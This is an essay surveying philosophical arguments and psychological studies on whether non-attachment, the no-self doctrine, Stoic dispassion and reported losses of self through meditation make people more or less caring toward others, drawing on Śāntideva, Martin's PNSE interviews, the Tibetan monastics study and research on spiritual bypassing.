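Mahāyāna and Theravāda Buddhists both assumed that a person could end craving and still help others, but they disagreed about whether ending craving was enough to make him do so. In the Pali scriptures, the Buddha is at first inclined not to teach after his awakening, but he changes his mind when a god pleads with him and he surveys the world with compassion. The later Mahāyāna movement took as its ideal the bodhisattva, who vows to become a buddha in order to free all beings. Its writers often criticised arahants, people who had ended craving, for seeking only their own release. Theravāda Buddhists, who kept the arahant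 ideal, could answer that the Buddha was himself an arahant and taught for some 45 years.

### Śāntideva's argument from no-self

The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva offered a reason to help others that doesn't seem to depend on anyone's particular desires. His argument, in the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, uses the Buddhist doctrine that there is no lasting self.

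Śāntideva starts from the fact that everyone wants happiness and dislikes suffering, and asks what is so special about himself that he should protect only himself. Other people's pain does not hurt him, but his own future pain does not hurt him now either, and he still tries to prevent it. He rejects the reply that the future sufferer will be the same person, because he thinks a person is a series of mental events and a collection of parts, and is no more a single thing than a queue or an army is. Pain therefore has no owner, and if it is worth preventing at all, it is worth preventing wherever it occurs, simply because it is pain.

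Suppose a man sees his dentist today to avoid toothache next month. On Śāntideva's view, the man who would have the toothache is connected to him by memory and causation but is not strictly identical with him. The man at the dentist has therefore already gone to some trouble for someone who is, in a sense, another person, so he cannot refuse to help a neighbour just because the neighbour is someone else.

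Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, set out three reasonable interpretations of these verses, and note that not all of their collaborators agree with their survey. The best-known attack comes from the Buddhism scholar Paul Williams, who poses a dilemma in *Altruism and Reality*. If Śāntideva denies only a permanent, ultimate self, ordinary persons remain and can go on favouring themselves. If he denies ordinary persons too, he removes the ground for selfishness, but also everyone a bodhisattva could care about. Williams sees little sense in pain without someone who has it, or in compassion without someone to receive it.

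Mark Siderits replies in *The Reality of Altruism* (2000). On his reconstruction, persons are a useful fiction, but pains are real events that are bad whether or not anyone ultimately owns them. People do well to talk and plan as if they were persons, because there is less suffering when each looks after their own body. This avoids the charge of absurdity, but it requires accepting ownerless pains, which Williams found incredible.

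Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, questions a different assumption. Williams concedes that Śāntideva could escape the absurd consequences by treating persons as real in the everyday sense, but he seems to assume that such persons must be separate individuals. Śāntideva instead compares living beings to the parts of one body. A hand protects a foot, although it does not feel the foot's pain, because both belong to the same body.

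In *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Harris finds neither reply persuasive and concludes that the argument fails. He suggests that the verses may be a meditation technique. Their placement supports this reading, since they appear in the chapter on meditation and Śāntideva leaves his main treatment of metaphysics to the next one. Harris's later chapter on Śāntideva and the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who also denied a deep self, considers Susan Wolf's objection that facts about what a person is do not settle whom to care about. He thinks this objection probably defeats Parfit. Śāntideva can also draw on the Buddhist claims that everything people cling to is impermanent and bound up with suffering. If that makes the self a poor thing to cherish, there is less reason to put it first.

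Even read charitably, the argument only redirects a motive that people already have. Śāntideva assumes that suffering is worth preventing because nobody disputes it. If a person minds his own toothache, the argument gives him a reason to mind his neighbour's. But someone whose training had made him indifferent to his own pain could accept every step and be just as indifferent to his neighbour's, which would make him impartial but no help to anyone. Those who study and accept the doctrine may not even become less self-concerned, since in one experiment Tibetan monastics feared death more than people from other traditions did.

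### What a Stoic keeps

The Stoics of Greece and Rome aimed at *apatheia*, which means freedom from passion, not apathy. By a passion they meant a disturbance that rests on the false judgement that something outside a person's own character is truly good or bad for him. They thought grief includes the belief that a loss has damaged one's life. Their ideal person, the sage, would not believe this and so would not grieve.

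The Stoics thought a sage would still have three "good feelings": joy, caution, and a rational kind of wishing that included goodwill and affection. They also taught that people naturally start by caring for themselves and can extend that care to others. The Stoic Hierocles pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with close family nearest, then more distant relatives, fellow citizens and the whole human race. He urged people to draw the circles inward, for example by treating cousins as brothers. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, said that the sage would not feel pity but would still give his hand to the shipwrecked and money to the poor.

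Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher of emotion, thinks this loses something essential. In *Compassion*, she places the Stoics at the head of a tradition that rejects compassion as unworthy of both giver and receiver and as based on false beliefs about the value of external goods. She thinks those beliefs are often true. Food, health and children matter, and a person who feels nothing at their loss has misjudged them. In a 2009 conversation about her differences with the Stoics, published by the History of Emotions Blog as *An interview with Martha Nussbaum on Neo-Stoicism* (2012), she takes the view that "we shouldn't be Stoic" about what we rightly love.

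Humanist Contemplative's blog post *Comments on Martha Nussbaum Interview* (2009) defends the Stoics by arguing that a Stoicism covering only trivial things would be of little use, because the people we love most are the likeliest cause of great suffering. It also calls Nussbaum's example odd, since the man in it became unable to carry on with his life, and Stoic training should prevent that kind of collapse.

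This is a good answer about conduct, because someone who has collapsed cannot help others. It is less good at explaining why the sage should feed a hungry man if hunger is not really bad for the man. The Stoics replied that health and food are "preferred" though not strictly good, and compared the sage to an archer who does everything he can to hit the target while his own good lies in shooting well. On this comparison, the sage aims at getting the man fed, but his goal is his own virtue. It is doubtful that this counts as concern for the man for his own sake, even if the man always gets fed.

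### Evagrius and Schopenhauer

Evagrius Ponticus, a monk in the Egyptian desert in the late fourth century, borrowed the word *apatheia* from the Stoics. His *Praktikos*, a hundred short chapters on the ascetic life, appears in Kalvesmaki's *Guide to Evagrius Ponticus*. In it, faith, the fear of God, self-control and endurance lead to *apatheia*, which produces love. For Evagrius, resentment, greed and vanity prevent a monk from loving his brothers, so removing them lets love grow.

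Evagrius also denies that the monk stops desiring. He writes that the soul is working properly when its desiring part desires virtue and its spirited part fights for virtue. The training changes what the monk wants but not his capacity to want, so in Evagrius's view a monk without passions still has motives. Jerome, his contemporary, accused him of turning people into either stones or gods. Evagrius does set a high standard, since the soul must stay undisturbed both by things and by its memories of them. But the disturbances he wants to end are passions such as greed and anger, not the desire for virtue.

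Love is also part of the treatment for the passions. In one story, an old monk tells a brother troubled by fantasies at night to serve the sick while fasting, because nothing extinguishes such passions as well as mercy. So even if dispassionate monks are loving, that would not show whether the dispassion or the love came first. Evagrius's expectations are also modest, since he thinks it impossible to love all the brothers equally but possible to meet them all without resentment or hatred.

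Some of his examples are still chilling. A monk who hears that his father has died tells the messenger to stop blaspheming, since his father is immortal. The monk presumably means God, and he may have answered this way out of deep faith or because he had cut himself off from his family. Evagrius lists memories of home and parents among the thoughts that lead a monk into sadness.

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer came closest to accepting the objection. Welchman explains in *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy* that Schopenhauer held compassion to be the source of all the virtues, but also thought that a few people may still their will completely and reach a state he identified with nirvana. He thought that compassion moves a person to relieve another's suffering as if it were their own, a view that *Schopenhauer, Buddhism, and Compassion* finds closely parallel to Śāntideva's. But a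 person moved in this way wills something. *Compassion or Renunciation?* (2015) takes up this conflict and discusses a reading, for which there is much textual support, on which morality matters ultimately as a step towards the denial of the will. Compassion would then be a stage that the perfect ascetic leaves behind. A Buddhist or a follower of Evagrius can avoid this result because each keeps some wholesome desire at the end of the path. Avoiding it is harder for Schopenhauer, who located suffering in willing itself.

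### A sick child

Suppose a six-year-old girl has a dangerous fever, and consider how three different people would look after her.

Her father, an ordinary loving parent, wants her to live and is also terrified for himself. Usually both motives keep him at the bedside, but the fear can also drive him away. Epictetus, the Stoic teacher, questioned an official who had been so distressed by his daughter's illness that he ran away and stayed away until he heard that she was better. The official thought this natural in an affectionate father. Epictetus asked whether he would have wanted the girl's mother and nurse to love her in the same way, and so leave her alone.

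A Stoic sage in the father's place would call the doctor and sit up all night. He wishes his daughter well, judges that her health is worth pursuing, and knows what a father owes his child. He has no urge to run away. If she dies, he will not think that his own life has gone wrong. Nussbaum would say he has failed to see what he lost. The girl might notice little difference that night, though many children would want a father who could be frightened for them.

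An arahant is normally a monk who has left his family, so imagine that he lives near the village. In a story from the monastic code, the Buddha finds a monk with dysentery whom the others have neglected because he is no use to them. The Buddha washes him and tells the monks that whoever would tend to the Buddha should tend the sick. An arahant who follows that example nurses the girl because she is suffering. Unlike the father, he would do the same for any other child in the village, and he does not dread losing her. When nothing more can help, he responds with equanimity.

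All three might do the same things until morning. Someone who was merely indifferent would look as calm as the arahant, but he would be slower to notice that the fever had risen, because his calm comes from not paying attention. So whether a calm person notices trouble and gets up to help, even when it is inconvenient, is better evidence of compassion than how serene he looks or feels.

### Measuring non-attachment

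Psychologists have begun to study a mild, everyday version of letting go. In 2010, Baljinder Sahdra and colleagues published a 30-item questionnaire on non-attachment, a flexible way of relating to one's experiences without clinging to or suppressing them. People rate their agreement with statements such as "When pleasant experiences end, I am fine moving on to what comes next." Adults who scored high also reported more empathy and generosity. They scored lower on measures of dissociation and of avoiding closeness, which is some evidence that high scorers are not simply cold.

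*Empathy and nonattachment independently predict peer nominations of prosocial behavior of adolescents* (2015) is a later study that used other people's judgments instead. Sahdra's group gave a seven-item version of the non-attachment scale to 1,831 Australian pupils aged about 15. Each pupil also named up to three boys and three girls in the same year who were ready to lend a helping hand, and up to three of each who were kind. For each standard deviation higher that pupils scored on non-attachment, they were between 7% and about 20% more likely to be nominated. If an average pupil received five nominations, one who scored a standard deviation higher would receive between five and six.

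The link held when the researchers allowed for self-esteem and for how much classmates liked each pupil, but most of the link with empathy disappeared. Non-attachment was almost unrelated to how readily pupils caught other people's feelings, but it went with a slightly better understanding of those feelings. Buddhaghosa would predict roughly this of someone who helps without sorrow. The exception was boys' opinions of girls, which were unrelated to non-attachment, and the researchers could not explain why.

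These findings are modest. The pupils answered only once, so being helpful and popular may make it easier to let things go, rather than the reverse. One statement on the scale, "I can take joy in others' achievements without feeling envious", comes close to describing a kind person, so part of the link may come from the wording. Marshall, Ciarrochi and colleagues (2019), in *Is Self-Compassion Selfish?*, followed 2,078 pupils for four school years and found that self-compassion, a related trait, also predicted how helpful their classmates thought they were. But self-compassion is kindness toward oneself, and a person can have plenty of it and still crave a great deal.

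Whitehead, Bates and colleagues moved closer to the Buddhist idea in *Letting Go of Self* (2018), developing a seven-item scale for non-attachment to one's ideas about oneself and testing it on three samples of between 338 and 445 people. The scale still relies on self-report, so people who are attached to seeing themselves as unattached may score well on it. Sahdra's 15-year-olds reported that they cope when pleasant things end, which is very different from no longer craving them.

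## What happens to the motives of people who report a lasting loss of self?

Some adults claim a much bigger change than anything on Sahdra's scale. They say their sense of being a separate person faded, often suddenly, and has not come back. Buddhists call this awakening or enlightenment, some Christians call it union with God, and atheists report it too. Martin (2020), in *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, calls all of these persistent non-symbolic experience, or PNSE. He chose "non-symbolic" because it was the only term the people he wanted to study would readily accept.

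### Martin's interviews

Martin searched books and public documents for people who described such an experience, wrote to them, and asked them to suggest others. Participants had to report at least a year in PNSE and belong to a community that supported the claim. Over three years he met 319 of them in person, usually at home, and most interviews lasted 6 to 12 hours. On average they were 54 years old and had been in PNSE for ten years. Most were men, and most lived in the United States. Most had practised meditation or contemplative prayer, but about 14% never had. About half had taken hallucinogens, though nobody named a drug as the trigger. The change came during prayer for some, in deep despair for others, and for one person while reaching for the soap in the shower.

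Martin asked about the sense of self, thoughts, emotions, perception and memory, but not systematically about concern for others, so his evidence on it is incidental. Nobody had measured these people beforehand, and most were comparing themselves with how they remembered being years earlier. Recruiting by recommendation also favours people who are pleased with the change and known for it. Martin came across 17 people who had lost persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE), nine of them during a time of extreme stress, but he left them out of the full interviews because they no longer met his criteria.

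Martin also has a professional interest in the subject. Closer To Truth's biographical page *Jeffery Martin* describes him as a specialist in testing "transformational techniques". The reviewer at the blog Slate Star Codex (2019) points out that Martin practises Reiki, a form of spiritual healing, but still thinks the project deserves a look. Martin did the interviews himself and was the main person sorting the answers into types, so his paper is best read as a large collection of anecdotes from one careful but sympathetic listener.

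### Fewer thoughts about oneself, less emotion, less sense of choosing

Almost all the participants said they now had far fewer thoughts about themselves. When Martin asked them to estimate the reduction, they nearly always said between 80% and 95%. They could still plan and solve problems, and many felt they had become better at doing so. They also described less fear and worry and a steady sense that life was fundamentally okay, although their circumstances had generally not improved.

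Martin grouped the accounts into "locations", a word he chose to avoid implying that one was better than another. About 95% of participants fell into the first four.

| Location | Sense of self | Emotion | Sense of choosing and acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger than the body, but still with a centre | Full range, but negative emotions pass quickly | Present |
| 2 | No centre: seeing without anyone who sees | Increasingly positive | "There is no doer", but each situation seems to have a correct choice |
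| 3 | Merging with God or an all-pervasive consciousness | One constant feeling of compassion, joy and love | Present, but choosing correctly matters little |
| 4 | No individual self and no thoughts about it | None, apart from traces such as frustration | Absent: life unfolds and the person watches |

The step from Location 3 to Location 4 matters most for concern for others. People at Location 3 said they felt an impersonal or divine compassion nearly all the time. Those who moved to Location 4 lost it along with their other emotions, yet they reported greater well-being than before. Hardly any of Martin's participants wanted to return to an earlier state, so people can apparently lose the feeling of compassion and be glad they did. A few went beyond Location 4, and some of them said that emotions came back in an impersonal form. What they now described as love often sounded nothing like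 ordinary love.

Losing the sense of choosing did not stop people from acting. Martin's participants at Location 4 included a doctoral student, a young professor with a promising career and an executive who sat on several boards. But some drives may have weakened. Martin asked a heterosexual man at Location 4 about the women sunbathing around them on campus. The man said that his eyes sometimes turned towards one of them, which he attributed to reflex, but that nothing further happened. In Robinson and Berridge's terms, the cue still caught his attention but no longer seemed to make him want anything.

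Other commitments seem to have survived. Environmentalists generally remained environmentalists, and other people rarely became environmentalists. Some still worried about global warming while feeling that everything was fundamentally okay. Parents at Location 4 might forget a doctor's appointment but still pick up their child from school every day. Habit may explain the school pickup, so it is weak evidence of how much the parent cares. Martin also did not check whether people gave or campaigned less once they felt, as many at Location 3 did, that the world could not be other than it is.

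### What other people noticed

Many participants expected to have to explain themselves at work after the change, and were puzzled when a whole day passed without anyone noticing. Martin found that their mannerisms, hobbies, politics and tastes in food and clothing had changed very little, and many never told their families. The main exception was people who had been depressed, whose friends and relatives noticed that they were better.

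Martin followed up on three people who were going through a stressful time. One was a retired doctor whose father and sister had died within a week, and who was also having serious trouble with one of his children. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. Meanwhile, a colleague of Martin's was separately asking the doctor's girlfriend the same questions. She said that he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite, was tense and was in a noticeably different mood. The doctor's medical training should have helped him spot these signs, but he had noticed none of them. The other two cases showed the same mismatch.

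A 2014 laboratory experiment at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar gap in beginners. Researchers coached some volunteers in meditation for three days, then put everyone through an interview with openly hostile evaluators. The meditators reported less stress than the others but had higher levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

The doctor's poor sleep suggests that he still cared about his father and sister even though he felt calm, which is some evidence that equanimity need not mean indifference. But if he could not detect his own distress, he may also have misjudged how he treated other people, so his girlfriend would be a better judge of his kindness. Martin interviewed partners only in these few cases, and he asked them about stress rather than kindness.

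In an online discussion of Martin's research, one critic called PNSE "wireheading", a term for stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of achieving anything. On this view, people gain well-being and certainty but do nothing differently. The criticism is too strong for those who recovered from depression, since their relatives could see the difference, but it is reasonable when someone claims that awakening made them kinder and cannot name anyone else who noticed.

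### Byrnes's explanation

Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher, has offered an explanation of how someone's inner life could change so much while their behaviour changes so little.

1. The brain learns to predict the world, and part of what it learns is a model of its own workings. In most people this model includes what Byrnes calls the Active Self, an inner agent that wants things, makes decisions and seems to be the ultimate cause of what the person does.
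2. Some forms of meditation involve noticing each thought and intention as it arises. The meditator sees that thoughts come up for reasons of their own, without an inner agent producing them. Eventually the Active Self explains nothing, and the brain stops using it.
3. The Active Self had linked awareness to the person's body, feelings, goals and reputation. Without it, fewer thoughts lead back to "me".
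4. Some of the loops that kept worry going therefore break.

Byrnes illustrates the last step with an email in which a friend says she has news about her health and needs to talk. The recipient feels anxious, which makes him think she may be seriously ill, which makes him more anxious. That loop is about the friend, and it stops if she turns out to be fine. But he may also notice his anxiety, think of himself as an anxious person, and grow anxious about that. Without the Active Self, noticing the anxiety no longer leads to thoughts about "me", so nothing sustains the second loop.

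If this is right, PNSE mainly removes anxiety about oneself. The reader would still be concerned about his friend, because the idea that she is ill can cause anxiety on its own. Byrnes expects some of that anxiety to fade too, since the reader's dwelling on his own nervousness is one thing that keeps reminding him of her illness.

The sources of motivation stay largely in place, because the Active Self was only the brain's explanation of the person's behaviour, not its cause. Byrnes compares this to telling Julius Caesar that Jupiter does not make lightning. Caesar might conclude that there is no lightning, but storms would continue as before. Similarly, a professor at Location 4 can still write articles while feeling that nobody is writing them.

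However, Byrnes thinks anxiety is useful because people tend to ignore unpleasant problems, and anxiety keeps their attention on a problem until they deal with it. Too much anxiety leaves a person unable to get out of bed, but too little may lead them to neglect goals that matter to them. Hafenbrack's guilt experiments are consistent with this view. Someone whose worries fade faster may be easier to live with but may also take longer to return a friend's call.

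Byrnes says he has only several hours of meditation experience and holds these opinions with low confidence. He based the account partly on Martin's paper, so its agreement with Martin's findings is not independent support. In a later note, he says he now thinks the second half of the account, which includes his explanation of why anxiety fades, is "kinda wrong" and that he is preparing a new version. The comparison with lightning comes earlier and relies less on the details of the worry loops.

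### What meditators objected to

One of several experienced meditators who discussed the explanation with Byrnes online said he had been in PNSE for more than a year. He found no major errors, but argued that the old self remains built into habits of behaviour rather than just lying dormant. He thought replacing those habits takes a great deal of further work that few people, if any, ever complete. If so, awakening alone would not make a selfish person generous, because the person would still have the habits formed while feeling like a separate self.

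Another commenter, who believed he had experienced a loss of self, objected to the account of equanimity. He said that breaking a worry loop might shorten an emotion, but equanimity makes an experience more pleasant, or less unpleasant, while it lasts. He found it easier to apply to physical pain than to anxiety, and it also improved his enjoyment of music. He argued that worry loops explain none of this. Byrnes replied that they seemed to be using the word "equanimity" differently. They agreed that even very skilled meditators probably can't switch off the bodily side of anger or anxiety at will, though they may be able to keep it from controlling their thoughts.

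A third commenter argued from the Tibetan tradition that Byrnes had described only one kind of path, in which the meditator learns to watch experience as a detached witness. He thought the witness was another form of separation and that the goal was to let go of it too. Whether or not he is right about awakening, the distinction matters for motives because a person who feels like a spectator of her own life may treat her neighbour differently from someone who feels no boundary between herself and her neighbour. Researchers who put both under one label could miss the difference.

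Another reader said that after his own experiences he found it harder to act in bad faith, and asked whether awakening might help to produce a well-behaved AI. Byrnes provisionally assumed that people in PNSE are about as kind as everyone else. He suggested asking whether they give more to charity and whether other people see them get angry less often, but neither he nor the reader knew of any evidence on this. Byrnes added that some obvious comparisons would mislead. For example, people in PNSE may well be more likely to be vegan, but that could be because many of them are Buddhists.

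### Monks who deny the self and fear losing it

Martin's participants said they no longer felt like separate selves. A person can also believe there is no self because a teacher said so, and Śāntideva's argument suggests that this belief should itself make people less selfish. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction by comparing monastics from Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and American Christians and non-religious people recruited online. The study also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

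The monastics had absorbed the doctrine of no-self. Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. The monastics averaged 6 across the three periods, compared with 49 for lay Tibetans and 79 for Americans, and every monastic gave 0 for five years. They also rejected the idea of an unchanging core self almost as firmly as scholars said an ideal Buddhist would. When asked what helped them cope with the prospect of death, 95% chose the statement that there is no lasting self.

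Participants then rated how much various aspects of dying frightened them. Four of the 31 items measured fear of the self's destruction, which the doctrine ought to remove. On these items, the monastics averaged 5.74 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the most fear. The other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63, and the scholars said that a good Buddhist should score 2.23. The monastics' fear of death in general was about the same as that of most other groups.

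To measure generosity, the researchers asked participants to imagine that they would die of a disease in six months. They could take a dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years. Of the monastics, 72% kept the medicine every time, compared with 34% of the Hindus, 31% of the non-religious Americans and 26% of the American Christians. The difference in average scores was about one standard deviation, which is large, and it may be an underestimate because most monastics already had the most selfish score possible.

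Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations. The monastics may have been more honest, but that requires everyone else to have been less honest. They may have thought that a monk or nun does more good than a random stranger, in which case keeping the medicine need not be selfish. They may not have truly believed the doctrine, although they affirmed it in every way the researchers asked.

The researchers prefer an explanation based on a distinction made by Buddhist philosophers. People can reason their way out of a belief in a self, but they also have an innate sense of self, which the philosophers say only prolonged meditation can remove. Remembering and imagining one's own life keeps that sense strong. Even the Tibetan saint Milarepa, in the most famous Tibetan autobiography, describes being overcome with grief when he found his mother's bones. Monastics may therefore still feel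 like the same person from year to year, while their doctrine denies the soul that a Christian or Hindu expects to survive death. Death would then end the only self they feel they have. One problem with this explanation is that the monastics believed in life after death no less than the other groups did.

A simpler possibility is that some participants misread the questionnaire. It ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. There is no direct evidence of this, and lay Tibetans answered the same questionnaire without such an odd result. Misreading the scale would also not explain the medicine choices, which Nichols and colleagues cite as a reason to think the fear result is real.

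The researchers did not give the medicine task to lay Tibetans or Bhutanese, so the selfish choices might reflect something about Tibetan exile communities, or how people in them understood the story, rather than monastic training. The choices were also hypothetical. In a companion paper on Buddhist upbringing, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues say that its effects on people's sense of self, ethical attitudes and attitudes to death are often significant but "not always expected".

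None of the monastics was a long-term meditator, so the study shows nothing about awakening. It does weaken the claim that accepting the no-self doctrine makes people generous. To test the experience rather than the doctrine, researchers could give the medicine task to people like Martin's participants, who report that the feeling of self has gone, and compare them with friends of the same age and religion.

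### When feeling or motivation goes flat

Some meditators lose feelings they wanted to keep. Willoughby Britton and Jared Lindahl, who study the difficulties meditators run into, have interviewed people who reported a loss of motivation, flattened emotion and depersonalisation, a sense of being detached from oneself. Britton said that every retreat centre her team visited had at least a dozen horror stories. Psychotic breaks and problems with thinking were common in these stories, often temporary but sometimes lasting for years. One meditator told her that practising letting go of concepts had damaged his ability to remember what words and colours meant.

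Depersonalisation sounds much like persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE). Some of Martin's participants had no religious tradition to explain what had happened to them, feared that they had a mental disorder and sought help. Clinicians often told them that their descriptions resembled depersonalisation, except that the experience was positive. Whether the experience is positive may depend partly on what people expect. A monk who has spent years hoping to lose his sense of self will probably welcome a state that would frighten someone who took up meditation to sleep better.

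Britton's team looked for people with difficulties and Martin looked for people who claimed a lasting transformation, so neither set of interviews can show how often each outcome occurs. A review of research on meditation's adverse effects, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, found such effects in 65% of the studies it covered, most often anxiety, depression and problems with thinking. Because that figure counts studies, the proportion of meditators who are harmed could be far smaller.

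One meditator who spoke to Britton's team could feel nothing for her two young children. She still got them ready for bed and kissed them goodnight, but she said that "there was no emotional connection. It was like I was dead." An observer counting kind acts would have found nothing wrong. She took no comfort in her calm, unlike Martin's participants at Location 4, and knew that something was missing. Her children would be worth asking, because they were the most likely to notice if the bedtime routine had changed.

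## Can spiritual practice make people feel superior or avoid their problems?

The mother in Britton's interviews knew something was missing. Other practitioners may be just as distant without knowing it, and may even be proud of their calm. Psychotherapists have described people who use spiritual practice to avoid their problems, and social psychologists have tested whether it inflates people's opinions of themselves. Either could make someone care less about others while believing she cares more.

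### Welwood's idea of spiritual bypassing

John Welwood, an American psychotherapist and Buddhist, introduced the term "spiritual bypassing" in the 1980s for something he had noticed in his Buddhist community and in himself. In Fossella's interview *Human Nature, Buddha Nature*, he defines it as using spiritual ideas and practices to avoid facing unresolved emotional issues, psychological wounds and unfinished developmental tasks.

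Suppose a woman tells her husband that he has missed dinner three times this week without phoning, and that she feels he doesn't care. He has meditated for ten years, and he replies gently that he has learned to accept things as they are and that her distress comes from clinging to expectations. This sounds like Buddhist teaching, and he may be calm. But he has not apologised or offered to phone next time, and they are now discussing her faults instead of his. With the equanimity that Buddhaghosa described, he would also have stayed calm, but he would have listened to her.

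Welwood explains such cases with attachment theory, the study of how early bonds affect later relationships. Children whose parents are never emotionally available learn to need nothing from anyone. As adults, they may be drawn to the ideal of non-attachment because it makes their fear of closeness look like an achievement. Welwood thinks they are still clinging, but to the denial that they need love. He says they tend to dismiss other people's needs because they dismiss their own. He thinks the damage is worst in close relationships, so a yogi living alone might never notice it.

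Welwood also describes long-term students who have developed some compassion, but for whom helping has become a duty or a way to feel good about themselves. He says others use their spiritual brilliance to manipulate people. He does not conclude that practitioners should give up non-attachment. He admires the Tibetan teacher Chagdud Tulku, who said he remained deeply attached to his students, family and country while recognising that the attachment had no inherent reality.

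Welwood's evidence comes mostly from his own clients and community. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to have problems, so his cases can't show how common bypassing is. They also can't show that practice caused the avoidance. Without the practice, the husband in the example might have blamed pressure at work instead. The label "bypassing" is easy to misuse, since an unreasonable partner could apply it to any calm reply.

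### The questionnaire and its limits

Fox, Cashwell and Picciotto published a questionnaire to measure spiritual bypassing in 2017. *East meets West*, a study that used it in Poland and Vietnam, describes 13 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Nine are about avoidance, such as the belief that it is better to cure emotional problems by being spiritually advanced. The other four are about "spiritualizing", or exaggerating the spiritual meaning of ordinary events. One of these is the belief that people in trouble have done something wrong spiritually, which gives those who hold it a reason to blame a sick friend instead of visiting him.

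Other statements would fit many devout people who are not avoiding anything. For example, a widow who prays before phoning her sister would agree that the first thing she wants to do when in emotional pain is pray or meditate about it.

Motiño, Saiz and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Spiritual Bypass*, gave a Spanish version of a spiritual bypass scale to 262 Hondurans and 173 Spaniards. They expected people with more stress and less social support to score higher. In Honduras, high scorers instead had more support, had fewer stressful events and attended church more regularly. The scale may partly measure how religious people are, or people who avoid their troubles may also report fewer of them. Questionnaire answers can't show which explanation is right.

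Self-report is a particular problem here because people who successfully avoid their problems don't notice they are doing it. The husband would probably score low, and his wife would be a better source. The original scale included a statement about how people react when someone confronts them, but Motiño and colleagues dropped it because it confused their pilot group.

Some researchers also doubt that bypassing is always a fault. *It helps me cope*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, treats bypassing as an adaptive response to unbearable pain, and one that people can outgrow without giving up their spiritual life. A grieving person who relies on talk of acceptance for a few months may be coping as well as anyone could.

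### Does practice quiet the ego?

Many yogis and Buddhists teach that practice reduces self-importance. Jochen Gebauer, a psychologist at the University of Mannheim, contrasted this with what he and his colleagues call the self-centrality principle: practising any skill makes it more central to how a person sees herself, and people overrate themselves on whatever is central to them. A keen amateur cook, for example, is likely to overrate her cooking. By the same principle, people who practise yoga or meditation should overrate themselves at it.

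Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested both predictions in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*. Over 15 weeks, they repeatedly questioned 93 students from eight German yoga schools, sometimes just after a class and sometimes after at least 24 hours without yoga, and compared each student's two sets of answers. In a second experiment, 162 experienced meditators answered questions repeatedly over four weeks, either before or after listening to a loving-kindness meditation.

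The researchers measured self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably, in three main ways. Yoga students compared their skills with those of the average student in their class, and meditators rated how loving or free from egotism they were compared with the average participant. Everyone also answered questions about self-esteem and about communal narcissism, or grandiosity about one's own goodness, with statements such as "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding."

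The table gives the changes after practice in standard deviations, from the paper's online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*.

| Measure | After yoga | After loving-kindness meditation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above average | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Communal narcissism | 0.21 | 0.04 (could be zero) |
| Self-esteem | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary narcissism, such as enjoying authority | 0.01 (could be zero) | not measured |
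| Claiming to know things that do not exist | not measured | −0.05 (could be zero) |
| Overrating one's skill at reading emotions | not measured | 0.06 (could be zero) |

None of the three main measures fell, which is evidence against the claim that a session of practice quiets the ego. But the increases were small. On an 81-point scale with 41 as average, the meditators already rated themselves at about 51 when they had not just meditated. By a rough calculation, meditating added another point or two. Gebauer's group calls some of its evidence "extreme", but this refers to how much better the data fit an increase than a decrease, not to the size of the increase.

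The researchers could check people against a right answer or a test score only in the last two rows. They asked meditators how familiar they were with several kinds of meditation, including one they had made up, "vipannana meditation". Meditating did not make people more likely to claim they knew it. The researchers warn that these two measures were not very reliable, so the results are weak evidence either way. Still, the evidence for inflation comes entirely from people's opinions of themselves.

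Gebauer and colleagues also found that a session boosted the egos of people with many years of practice about as much as those of newer practitioners. This weakens the idea that the ego grows quieter with experience, but it doesn't show that the boosts accumulate over the years.

Vaughan-Johnston, Jacobson and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, repeated both experiments in Canada with 97 yoga students and 300 university students, after registering their plans. Self-enhancement rose again, but they did not clearly reproduce the finding that practicing a skill makes it more central to people's identity, which is supposed to cause the rise. They attribute this to differences in measures and samples, and the combined data from both countries supported all of Gebauer's conclusions. The rise in self-enhancement therefore looks fairly reliable, though its explanation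 is less certain.

### What the critics say

Lumma, Heidenreich and Michalak (2019), in *How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?*, object to how Gebauer's group defined and measured a quiet ego. A person with a quiet ego need not think badly of herself, so she could agree that she takes a positive attitude towards herself. The critics also suspect that practice raised the ratings by improving people's mood. Physical effects may have contributed too. In an experiment reported in *Yoga Poses Increase Subjective Energy and State Self-Esteem* (Golec de Zavala, Lantos and Bowden, 2017), yoga poses made people feel more energetic and raised their self-esteem compared with "power poses", which people associate with dominance.

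*Mind–Body Practice Is Related to Pro-environmental Engagement Through Self-compassion and Global Identity* (Loy, Clemens and Reese, 2022) compared 211 people who had practised yoga or meditation for several years on average with 190 who did neither. The practitioners did not have higher self-esteem. On communal narcissism, they scored higher only on the part about influencing the world for the better, and they were no more likely than the others to think themselves unusually caring towards the people around them.

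The practitioners also identified more with humanity as a whole, which Loy and colleagues define as including concern for all people. Through this identification, practice was indirectly associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour. These are self-reports, and people who already felt concern for humanity may be more likely to take up yoga. But the results don't fit well with the view that practitioners are mainly self-absorbed.

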